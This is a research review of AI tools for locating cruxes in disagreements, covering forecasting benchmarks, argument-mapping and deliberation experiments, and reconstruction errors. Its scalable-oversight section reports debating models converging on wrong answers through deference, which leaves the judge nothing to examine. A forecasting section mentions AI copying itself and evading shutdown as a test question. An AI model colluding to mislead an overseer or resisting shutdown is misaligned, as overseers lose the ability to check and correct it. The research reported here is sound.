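For a market at 50%, a score of 0.007 is equivalent to a move to about 55%, 0.016 to 57%, and 0.129 to 71%. Only the top three models beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, and the tests didn't correct for making eight comparisons. The gap between the models and the oracle overstates how much models could improve, because some of the largest moves come from surprises that no model could have anticipated. Scores rose with general ability (r = 0.90 with an index of performance on other benchmarks), so the stronger models released since would probably do better.

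The cruxes also helped other models forecast somewhat better. Dai and colleagues told three more models how a crux had turned out and asked them to forecast the original question. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, their average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from GPT-5.4 helped much less. Many of its high-scoring cruxes were about announcements, which can move a price without being strong evidence about what will eventually happen.

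#### Small differences in wording

One question given to several models was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. When the police arrested two people, the market's probability rose from about 24% to 43%, and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, after traders had already reacted, and the second crux scored 0.002 bits.

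The benchmark therefore partly tests timing. Both cruxes were about the same investigation, and someone trying to understand the case might have found them equally helpful. Other news on the same day can also move a price, and that movement would count toward the crux's score.

Still, the choice of threshold often changes the answer to a crux. Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both included a number, 84% had different numbers and 24% had different answers. The threshold also matters when a tool asks Ben to suppose "the safeguards work". He might oppose the bill if they missed three patients in a thousand and support it if they missed one in a million, so he can't give a useful answer until the tool specifies a number.

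### When models look for the crux together

Scalable oversight is the problem of how people, or weaker models, can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In debate, a well-known proposal, two models defend opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces debate with a shared search for the crux, drawing on the double crux technique.

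In this version, each model reads the other's argument and picks out a disputed premise, inference or sub-question. It then updates its confidence in the two answers and either keeps its own answer or adopts the other model's. This continues until the models agree or have had five turns. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

The researchers tried this on 620 cases from difficult multiple-choice tests, in each of which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right only 19.6% of the time on their own, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from two models that hadn't interacted, and 62.1% after a search for cruxes.

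Jiang and colleagues scored only the final answers, so the improvement over debate doesn't show that the models found the correct cruxes. The two models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge's accuracy therefore mostly reflects how often the models agreed on the right answer, which they could do without finding a real crux.

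One model might defer to the other. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded moves, and 36% of its moves were from the right answer to the wrong one. That looks more like deference than like repeatedly discovering a decisive premise. The debaters had to defend their first answer to the end, so some of the advantage over debate may come from letting models change their answers, whether or not they look for cruxes.

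The gain looks smaller when compared with always accepting the first answer of the stronger model in each pair, which would have been right 64.6% of the time on average. The search for cruxes beat this rule for one pair of models (67.6% vs. 64.9%) but did much worse for the other (56.5% vs. 64.4%). With stronger judges, the search also lost its advantage over debate, which did about three percentage points better.

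Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both models settle on the wrong answer, leaving the judge no disagreement to examine. The trap would be worse on a moral question. If one model stood in for Ana and another for Ben, and each could adopt the other's conclusions, they might converge on a compromise that neither Ana nor Ben would accept. The point that divides Ana and Ben would then be missing from the transcript.

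### How well people do

People also find it hard to identify cruxes, so it would be unfair to expect these models to do it perfectly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

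Eleven participants were worried about this and eleven were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and met in pairs on video calls to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

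Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into precise questions. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful forecasts on four. For each, they estimated how likely the crux was to come true and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did.

These estimates gave the value of information for each person. The organisers also calculated a *value of discrimination*, which measures how much the answer should change the difference between two people's beliefs. A *convergent* crux should narrow that difference, and a *divergent* crux should widen it.

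The best convergent crux that 22 well-informed people could identify in two months was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of a sceptic and a worried participant, learning the answer should reduce the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

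The reason seems to be that the two sides were uncertain about different things. They probably didn't misunderstand each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. But a question that was informative for one side often did little to change the other's view. The most informative cruxes for the worried group were mostly about research on making AI safe, while those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

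Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that no forecast for 2030 would settle. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others. By the end of the project, the median sceptic's forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Several people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI, not because of anything they had heard in the project.

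Individuals did find cruxes that mattered to them. At least half of each group had one that was at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. In the report's example, someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that a crux comes true. They would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. By the formula above, the crux provides about 0.04 bits of information, compared with 0.81 for knowing the final answer.

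All these figures depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. Those who said they would move a little may move a lot when the evidence arrives, or not at all. The study's cruxes also had to be ones that would be settled within seven years, though the risk extends to the end of the century. There may be better cruxes that take longer to settle.

### What carries over to value disagreements

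Ana and Ben could apply the same procedure to part of their disagreement by turning (c) into a forecast, such as how many deaths under pressure an independent review would find in the law's first five years. Each would estimate the chance of different results and say what they would think of the law in each case. They might find that (c) is a divergent crux, because a result that reassured Ana could horrify Ben.

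The procedure doesn't work for the ranking of autonomy and protection. No review or election will show which matters more, so there is no "before" and "after" to compare. Someone unsure about morality could say there is a 30% chance that protection should come first, and a tool could put that number into the formula. But no later event would show whether the number was reasonable, and a market on it would never pay out.

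The basketball test also suggests that a tool should get Ben's reasoning before looking for cruxes, even when there is no event. A list of the usual cruxes about assisted dying may be as sensible as the question about free throws, and have as little to do with how he thinks.

It would also help for a tool to reconstruct Ben's argument nine times and compare the results. If some runs give him the absolute premise about deaths under pressure and others give him the balancing one, the tool can ask him which he holds. The difference between runs doesn't identify his crux, because it comes from the model's reconstructions and not from Ben's views.

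The adversarial collaboration suggests reporting separate cruxes for each person, since the best one for Ana may not matter to Ben. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, a crux that no reconstruction of an argument would include. Ben might be moved more by hearing that other hospice workers had come to support the bill than by any premise in Ana's argument.

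Researchers could test crux-finding on moral questions by checking a tool's answers against people's own verdicts. They could ask several hundred people for their view of the bill and their reasons, then have the tool name a crux for each person. Each participant would give a new verdict supposing that the named point was different, then do the same for another of their reasons, picked at random. If people changed their verdict just as often for the random reason, the tool would have done no better than a random pick.

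Such answers would be weaker evidence than a market price because Ben, unlike a trader who misjudges how much the news matters, loses nothing if he is wrong about what would change his mind. The researchers could partly make up for this by contacting everyone again a year later and checking whether the people whose verdict had changed had also changed their view of the named crux.

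## Do argument maps and AI-assisted discussion help people understand a disagreement?

Even if a tool correctly reports that Ben's opposition to the bill rests on (d), his belief that intentionally ending a life is always wrong, Ana might still not understand why anyone would believe that. Experiments on argument maps and AI-assisted discussion have found related benefits. Students who spend months mapping arguments get better at analysing them, and a few minutes with a well-designed chatbot can improve the discussion that follows. But researchers have mostly measured test scores, attitudes and satisfaction, and rarely checked whether people found the crux.

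### Learning to map arguments

Some of the best evidence comes from a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. Students worked in groups of two or three to map excerpts from philosophy papers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" and Philippa Foot's "Killing and Letting Die". They grouped premises that support a conclusion only in combination, separated independent reasons, and marked implicit premises with a dashed border. These distinctions also help determine whether a premise is a crux. Students also spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received individual feedback from instructors.

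Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, compared 105 seminar students with 56 other first-years. They couldn't assign students at random, so they recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had been interested in the seminar but hadn't got a place. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the others got 0.5 more. Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d:

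d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

The effect size, d, was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But the seminar students had started about 1.5 questions behind the comparison group, and people with low first scores tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still impressive for one course.

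Cullen and colleagues used the LSAT to measure reasoning skill, but they also tested understanding. Seminar students and students in a large introductory philosophy course wrote essays on the same readings and topics. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay scored 15 from the seminar and 44 from the introductory course. The seminar essays were better overall (d = 0.87) and averaged 7.5 for understanding of the arguments, compared with 5.8 for the other essays. But these students were explaining arguments that professional philosophers had written out carefully, while Ana has to understand Ben from whatever he manages to say in a conversation.

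It is also unclear how much the maps contributed, because seminar students had intensive teaching in how to analyse arguments and the comparison students had none. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the teaching.

### The Melbourne courses

The seminar built on earlier work at the University of Melbourne, where researchers in the late 1990s began teaching critical thinking through extensive practice with mapping software. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports that their students improved by about 20% on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, an effect size of about 0.87, but there was no control group. Van Gelder, who helped devise the method, also pooled 26 before-and-after studies of similar courses and found an average effect of about 0.7, or 0.85 for the 15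 most intensive courses.

Students' critical thinking improves by about 0.11 over a semester at university even without a mapping course, so van Gelder credits a typical mapping course with a gain of about 0.6. An earlier meta-analysis found a gain of 0.34 for college critical thinking courses of all kinds. A later one, which also included schoolchildren, found an average of 0.30, according to Clearinghouse Unterricht (2023). On these figures, mapping looks about twice as effective as the usual methods. But the comparison is between different students and different tests, and many of the 26 studies are unpublished. Van Gelder notes that nobody had yet run a large randomised trial.

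The choice of test may matter even more. Cullen and colleagues describe studies in which students who learned argument mapping took both tests and gained only a third as much on the LSAT questions as on the California test. They suspect that the California test is poor. One of those colleagues, van der Brugge, concludes in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (2018) that most purpose-built tests of critical thinking fall short of the usual standards for psychological tests, and that even the reliable ones may measure little beyond intelligence or careful reading.

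Other researchers have often failed to reproduce the Melbourne gains. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, van Gelder (2006) replies that they keep leaving out something crucial, usually the practice. That could be right, since the most intensive courses in the pooled studies did best. But if students need a semester of practice before maps help them, a crux-finding tool that shows Ana and Ben their first map halfway through an argument may not achieve much.

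Newer research hasn't settled the matter. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education. Most were quasi-experiments, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The outcomes were mainly test scores, essays and the maps students drew, and the reviewers considered the studies too varied for a meta-analysis. For example, Crudele and Raffaghelli's *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping* found that Italian students' text comprehension and critical thinking improved over a four-day course, but the study had no comparison group.

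In a meta-analysis covering 1,235 students, summarised by Clearinghouse Unterricht, software that helps students argue together improved their argumentation skills (d = 0.39) but not their knowledge of the subject. People might likewise get better at arguing with someone without understanding that person any better.

### Maps of an opponent's argument

Someone good at analysing arguments could use the skill only to find holes in the other side's case. Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, tested whether a map makes people fairer to an argument they dislike. They gave online participants in North America an argument for building a wall on the US border with Mexico, either as prose or as a map with the same content.

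Opponents of the wall rated the prose argument as less intelligent than supporters did. With the map, people's prior views no longer strongly predicted their ratings, and opponents rated the argument much more highly than opponents who read the prose (d = 0.63). Opponents who saw the map also became slightly more supportive of the wall, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 for prose. Cullen and Sharma also tested a map with the same claims in an illogical order. It did no better than prose, so people weren't just impressed by a diagram.

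All of these outcomes are attitudes, and Ana could call Ben's argument intelligent but still misunderstand it. Participants did take a comprehension quiz, but the report doesn't compare the scores. The study was a pilot on a single topic, and the researchers looked at so many outcomes and subgroups that some differences probably arose by chance. For instance, opponents of the wall who saw the map rated its supporters as less immoral, but only if they had scored low on a test of reflective thinking.

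Maps might be more useful if people on both sides built one together. In *The Potential of Argument Visualisation Platforms to Promote Humility in Public Discourse*, Morrell, Smith and Spada describe a randomised trial of two platforms for discussing online news. Pol.is keeps participation simple to attract as many people as possible, while Deliberatorium has participants build a structured argument map. The abstract gives no results, but it lists the outcomes as engagement, usability, quality of deliberation, and participants' attitudes and behaviour, especially intellectual humility. A group could do well on all of these without working out exactly where its members disagree.

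### Double crux in practice

At CFAR's workshops, 49% of participants reported finding a double crux, but we don't know how many would have reported one after 20 minutes of ordinary conversation.

A controlled test could randomly assign pairs to use double crux or to talk for the same length of time. Afterwards, each person would privately write down what they think would change their partner's mind. Researchers could compare the answers, then ask each person to suppose that the named point was different and give a new verdict. This would show whether double crux helps people find cruxes and whether they understand each other's.

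The test should measure agreement separately from understanding. In the eight-week collaboration on AI risk, participants learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but most of the gap between their forecasts remained. If Ana comes to understand (d) and still supports the bill, the conversation may have been a complete success.

### Reflecting with a chatbot first

Before Ana and Ben talk to each other, each could spend a few minutes thinking aloud with a chatbot. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. In a text chat, each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police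 use live facial recognition in public.

All participants first read a short, neutral introduction to the policy, then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was instructed not to push them towards a conclusion. Others wrote answers to much the same questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

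A language model then scored the discussions on seven dimensions, including how well people justified their views, whether they respected counterarguments, and whether they tried to build consensus. Preparing with the chatbot helped most when the group started out divided:

| Effect of the chatbot on discussion quality (d) | All groups | Groups with opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with watching the video | 0.31 | 0.38 |
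| Compared with writing alone | 0.27 | 0.30 |

An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference, even though the questions were very similar, so the back-and-forth with the chatbot seems to matter. In groups where everyone started on the same side, quality was about the same regardless of how they had prepared.

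The same model, Gemma 4 31B, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to people who had picked up its phrasing. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's, had people check 108 messages, and concluded that the scores were reliable.

A bigger problem for finding cruxes is that a constructive message can score well whether or not it comes close to one. In one high-scoring message, a participant suggested requiring fewer hours from Medicaid recipients who are sick or injured. This doesn't show whether the group disagreed about what people owe in return for help or about how many recipients are able to work. Another participant argued that searches with a warrant would do the same job as live facial recognition without constant surveillance. This is much closer to a crux, because someone who came to believe it would have little reason left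 to support live scanning.

#### Did people understand their opponents better?

Li and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood the other side's reasons. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot rated their understanding higher than those who had written alone (d = 0.17) or watched the video (d = 0.16). After the discussion, these differences were no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the chatbot gave people some of the benefits of a discussion in advance, and that the others caught up once they had a real one. Empathy for opponents was still higher in the chatbot group than among those who had written alone (d = 0.15).

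These are self-ratings, which can fall when people learn something. Participants who wrote alone rated their understanding of the policy lower than the video watchers did (d = −0.20). Earlier research found that trying to explain how a policy works makes people realise how little they know about it, and Li and colleagues think that happened here. Similarly, Ana might feel that she understands Ben less well after a good conversation, because she has learned that his view isn't what she thought.

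#### Changing the view under discussion

The preparation also changed some people's opinions before they had talked to anyone:

| Preparation | Changed their rating before the discussion | Switched between for, against and neutral | Average change by the end (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 |

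By the end, the views of all three groups had shifted by about the same amount. The chatbot seems to have affected when people reconsidered more than how much. That should reassure anyone worried that it was steering them. But it also makes cruxes harder to find, because interviewing Ben may change his view before the tool has finished analysing it.

OSU Democracy Institute's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes a study in which people justified their survey answers to an AI interviewer. They gave richer reasons than usual, but their views on immigration and tariffs then became slightly more polarised. The questions may explain why views shifted in the opposite direction from those in Li and colleagues' experiment. Defending an answer is likely to bring its best supporting reasons to mind, while the chatbot in that experiment also asked people what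 they were assuming and how an opponent might think. A tool that begins by asking Ben to list his reasons should probably ask those questions too before asking for his verdict again.

### Adding AI to the conversation

AI can also contribute while people are talking. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five talked for ten minutes. A language model identified arguments that nobody had raised, and a bot introduced a randomly chosen one with the words "Have you considered". This widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew that the bot was an AI.

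A bot like this could help if neither Ana nor Ben had thought about whether doctors can tell a settled wish to die from a passing one. But a discussion can cover more arguments without helping people understand their disagreement, and a randomly chosen argument is unlikely to be the crux. It would be better for the bot to introduce missing arguments that could change someone's verdict.

Another approach is to help one person communicate. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) found that an AI chat assistant increased democratic reciprocity, roughly the willingness to respect an opponent's right to hold and argue for their view. The increase was mainly in the partner of the person who had the assistant. If Ana used one, Ben might respect her more, but this wouldn't show that he knew why she supports the bill.

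People can also practise with an AI opponent, as they do in CONSIDER. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to a version of GPT-4.1 that posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Conversations that challenged partisan expectations reduced polarisation, but people's attitudes can change without their understanding anyone's reasons.

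*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) studies AI-assisted political arguments and finds that their effect on people's attitudes towards the other side depends on how the dialogue is designed. One option is to have people argue their opponents' case, but they may argue for the position they imagine their opponents hold. If Ana had to argue against the bill, she might talk only about religion and never mention frightened patients.

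An ideological Turing test makes the exercise harder by asking people to sound like real supporters of the view they are defending. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, turned this into a game for 203 people to reduce hostility. It could also measure understanding. Ana would write the case against the bill, and people who share Ben's view would try to tell it apart from cases written by real opponents. If they couldn't, that would be better evidence that she understands the position than her own rating of her understanding.

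### Students who disagree: Sway

Cullen and DiBella's *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* describes Sway, which adds an AI facilitator to a text chat between two students. Students give their opinions on a topic their instructor has chosen, and Sway tries to pair each of them with someone who disagrees. The facilitator, called Guide, asks challenging questions, points out implicit assumptions and supplies facts. If a student writes something unconstructive, Sway suggests a more respectful way to make the same point.

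More than 11,000 students have used it, according to Heterodox Academy's *Sway* (2026). Their topics have included euthanasia, so some of them have presumably had a conversation much like Ana and Ben's. Sway's published results mostly concern attitudes and satisfaction:

- Of the students who started at an extreme, 56% finished with a more moderate view.
- The share of students with extreme views fell by 23%.
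- 92% felt comfortable sharing their honest opinions, and 93% felt that their partner respected them.

Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* adds that about 45% changed their mind about something related to the topic, and that partners ended about 1.5 points closer on a seven-point scale.

The comfort and respect ratings are encouraging for finding cruxes, since Ben is more likely to admit what would change his mind if he doesn't expect an attack. The opinion changes are harder to interpret without a comparison group. Someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, and people don't always give the same answer twice. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 17.4% of participants changed their rating after watching an unrelated video. Sway also pairs students because their answers are far apart, so some pairs would look closer the second time even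 if they had never talked.

The 23% fall is stronger evidence than the 56% figure. Random changes would also move some moderate students to the extremes, so they would be unlikely to shrink the extreme group by that much. But students might choose a milder answer out of politeness after a pleasant chat, or because they had spent half an hour thinking about the topic.

*The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Sway's developers define success as whether students understood the reasoning of the person they disagreed with, rather than whether they were persuaded. Cullen says that close to half of participants are surprised by the quality of the other side's reasons. This suggests that many students had underestimated their opponents, but the figure only reflects their impressions.

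Sway tests understanding more directly by giving students a personalised quiz on their partner's arguments after each chat. Average scores would be better evidence of understanding than any of the opinion figures, especially alongside scores from pairs who talked without Guide. The Arthur Vining Davis Foundations, which help fund Sway, describe the findings so far as preliminary and say a large study will examine students' openness to opposing views and understanding of competing arguments.

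A student could get a perfect quiz score without finding the crux. Ben's partner could correctly describe his worry about pressure, his doubts about safeguards and his belief that killing is wrong, without knowing which of them his position on the bill depends on. The quiz would also need the question "If the safeguards worked perfectly, would your partner support the bill?" Sway could check the answer by asking Ben.

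### Looking for agreement: the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, by contrast, aims to mediate between the members of a group by writing statements they can all endorse (Tessler et al., *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Its natural measure of success is therefore endorsement, and people can endorse a statement without identifying a crux.

Ana and Ben could probably both endorse the statement "No patient should die because of pressure from other people, and hospices need more support." That statement might be useful to a government, but it leaves open whether to pass the bill. The easiest way to write a statement they both accept is to leave out (d).

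Patrick Lin raises a more basic objection in a comment under Cullen and DiBella's article. Some disputes may have no reasonable common ground, so looking for a compromise could be inappropriate. Lin's example is the claim that everyone in a certain group is subhuman. An AI mediator would have to recognise such cases in advance, or it would treat every position as legitimate.

Lin also offers a partial reply, arguing that compromise can have practical value in a democracy even when it makes little logical sense. This is a good defence of the Habermas Machine in disputes like Ana and Ben's, because they have to live under the same law, and better hospice care would help patients whichever of them is right about the bill. The defence is much weaker when one side thinks the other shouldn't have rights.

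The two aims are easier to combine than they look, because people can also endorse a description of their disagreement. A tool might write: "We both want to protect frightened patients. Ana thinks the safeguards are good enough. Ben doubts it, but he would oppose the bill even if the safeguards were perfect, because he believes that intentionally ending a life is always wrong." If Ben didn't endorse this, he could say which sentence was wrong, and his answer would reveal something about his crux.

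## How do reconstruction errors change the crux that is reported?

A tool can correctly record nearly everything Ben says and still report the wrong crux. Suppose he opposes the bill because of (d), his belief that intentionally ending a life is always wrong. He also worries about (b), pressure on patients, and talks about it more because Ana shares the worry. If the tool records (b) and misses (d), it will report that his crux is whether the safeguards are reliable.

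If Ana then convinces him that the safeguards work, he will still oppose the bill. He will look unreasonable, because according to the tool's map he has accepted everything that should change his mind. Ana will also have had no chance to discuss (d) with him.

With or without (d), the map correctly shows Ben opposing the bill, so the error is hard to notice. The difference appears only when someone asks what he would think if the safeguards worked.

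### Five errors that move the crux

Each row of this table is a separate example:

| Error | What goes wrong | What the tool wrongly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | Ben says once that killing is wrong, and the tool leaves it out | Good safeguards would win Ben over |
| False link | Pressure and the wrongness of killing are each enough for Ben, but the tool links them as if he needed both | Answering either one would win Ben over |
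| Wrong implicit premise | Ben thinks one death under pressure is too many, but the tool has him weighing harms against benefits | A low enough number of deaths would win Ben over |
| Quoted view | Ben says "people tell me it's the patient's choice" before disagreeing, and the tool records this as his own view | Ana and Ben agree about choice |
| Merged claims | Ana says safeguards would catch pressure, Ben says patients would still feel it, and the tool treats these as opposite answers to one question | Ana and Ben disagree about how well safeguards work |

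The last error can create a double crux that doesn't exist, since Ana and Ben could both be right.

Steps meant to make a map easier to read can introduce errors. Pirozelli and colleagues' pipeline has an optional step that merges closely connected statements, such as a conditional and its implication. Suppose Ben says, "If even one patient dies under pressure, the law is wrong, and somebody will." Ana might accept the prediction but reject the principle. If the pipeline merges the two, it can record that she disagrees but not which one she rejects.

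Another optional step deletes a direct link between two statements when an indirect path already connects them. These links are often left over from how the pipeline builds its graph, so deleting them usually makes sense. But Ben might think patients' feeling of being a burden counts against the bill in two ways: it could lead to pressure, and the law might seem to confirm that they are a burden. Deleting the direct link would remove the second reason, and the map would then show safeguards as answering his whole worry. A tool for finding cruxes should probably leave both steps out.

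### A view credited to the wrong person

The crux prototype for Talk to the City made the quotation error with a real writer, the AI researcher Katja Grace. *Finding cruxes in T3C* traces how she ended up on the "disagree" side of a crux. The tool had recorded her as claiming that work on AI capabilities is crucial for learning about alignment and contributing to it, based on a line in her essay that described capabilities research as "so helpful for learning on the path to working on alignment". That line came from a list of other people's opinions that Grace was discussing.

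Misattributing one opinion therefore changed which side Grace appeared to be on. The developers caught the mistake by tracing the crux to the claim, the claim to the quotation, and the quotation to the full essay. Someone who stopped at the quotation would have found Grace's own words and might well have concluded that the tool was right.

A related error is to report an opinion without saying whose it is. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the proposed TikTok ban in the United States and asked questions a journalist might ask. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they added interpretations the documents didn't support or stated someone's opinion as fact. For example, a senator's view at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. A tool could similarly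 treat Ben's remark that doctors miss pressure as fact and never ask whether Ana accepts it.

### How errors add up

A crux often depends on several links, and each one is a chance to go wrong. In short textbook arguments, about 81% of the links that Pirozelli and colleagues checked were correct. Suppose a premise reaches Ben's conclusion through five links, each with a 0.81 probability of being right, and that the errors are *independent*, meaning that a mistake in one link doesn't make a mistake in another more or less likely. The probability that the whole chain is intact is

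0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35

So all five links would be right only about 35% of the time. With three links, the figure would be 53%, and with ten, 12%. For all five to be right 90% of the time, each link would have to be right about 98% of the time.

The errors probably aren't independent, though. The pipeline first picks out the main conclusion, then its premises, then the premises of those premises. If it picks the wrong conclusion, it goes on to look for premises of the wrong claim. Without independence, an accuracy of 0.81 per link means that a five-link chain could be intact anywhere from 81% of the time, if the links were always all right or all wrong together, down to 5%, if no chain ever contained more than one mistake (1 − 5 × 0.19 = 0.05).

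Hagar and colleagues found some evidence that errors cluster within responses. About 40% of Gemini's responses contained at least one unsupported statement, and those responses averaged four each. Errors scattered at random at the same overall rate, 1.6 per response, would have affected about 80% of responses. ChatGPT's errors were much less clustered, averaging 1.5 per faulty response. The study covered only 40 responses and counted errors in summaries, not in argument links, so the exact figures matter little. But if errors in maps cluster in the same way, a tool that finds one mistake in Ben's map should recheck the rest of it.

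### When an error is harmless

Some errors make no difference, and two can cancel out. In the earlier chain, (c) attacks (b), and (b) attacks (a), the case for the law. If a tool mislabels both attacks as support, it will still count (c) in favour of the law.

*Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* gives a more general test from formal argumentation. It calls an uncertain argument or attack *irrelevant* if its presence never affects whether a given set of arguments is acceptable. Suppose Ana accepts (a) and (c), and the tool can't determine whether Ben meant (b) as an objection to the law or only as a remark about hospices. Ana's position is admissible either way, because (c) defends it if (b) is an attack.

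However, an error can change someone's crux while leaving their verdict unchanged. Suppose Ana ranks protection above autonomy. If (b) attacks (a), she wouldn't support the law without (c), so (c) is a crux for her. If (b) doesn't attack (a), she would support the law even without (c), so (c) isn't a crux. Her verdict is the same in both maps. A crux set is a combination of changes that would reverse a person's verdict, but wouldn't if any were left out. For finding cruxes, an error is harmless only if it leaves all of a person's crux sets unchanged.

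### Random errors and one-sided errors

Running a tool twice on the same text can produce different maps. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed "considerable variability" in the structure of their graphs from one run to the next, but they didn't measure it, and their published scores come from a single set of graphs for each model. Ben's crux might therefore depend partly on which run he got.

Random variation like this adds noise, but it doesn't consistently help either side. Suppose a tool interviews 1,000 supporters of the bill and 1,000 opponents, and misses a decisive argument for 20% of each group. It misreports 200 people on each side. If it instead misses one for 10% of supporters and 30% of opponents, its overall accuracy is the same, but it is three times as likely to misreport an opponent as a supporter. If the missing argument is usually (d), a minister reading the results would overestimate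 how many opponents better safeguards could win over. Interviewing more people would average out the random errors but not this bias.

Equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment either. If someone has two sufficient reasons for a view and the tool misses one, the other looks like a crux, even though the person would hold the view without it. This error is harder to notice than missing someone's only reason, because the map still looks complete. At the same rate of omission, the side with more people who have two sufficient reasons will have more false cruxes attributed to it.

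### Do models represent some positions less faithfully?

Most of the evidence comes from summaries, where a model must decide what each person said and what to keep. For *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to recover each speaker's position from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. If little of the speech could be recovered, the summary had represented that speaker poorly.

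Most of the models represented speakers from left-of-centre parties more completely than other speakers. This was mainly because the summaries left out more of what the other speakers had said; they didn't misstate it much more often. Omissions like this would hide (d). The analysis adjusted for when people spoke but not for how long or clear their speeches were, which could explain part of the gap.

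All the models except GPT-5 also favoured speakers at the beginning or end of a debate. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not significantly change this. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries by theme reduced the effect of speaking order, but the gap between parties remained. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the party gap could be measured only with this method, because the ordinary summaries left out too many speakers from every party.

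Common accuracy scores can miss such problems. Cunningham and colleagues invented a short debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo wants pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 on a standard similarity measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. When the researchers scored each speaker separately, the swapped summary fell to 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56. A tool for Ana and Ben needs to be scored by speaker too, because a map that attributes Ben's arguments to Ana is useless even if it contains all the right arguments.

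The side that a summary favours varies between models. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles. The summaries from smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, while about 63% and 66% of the content from two Gemma-3 models leaned right. Centrist views made up at most 22% of any model's output, although a third of the articles were centrist. A model might therefore give less space to someone who would support the bill under strict conditions than to either Ana or Ben.

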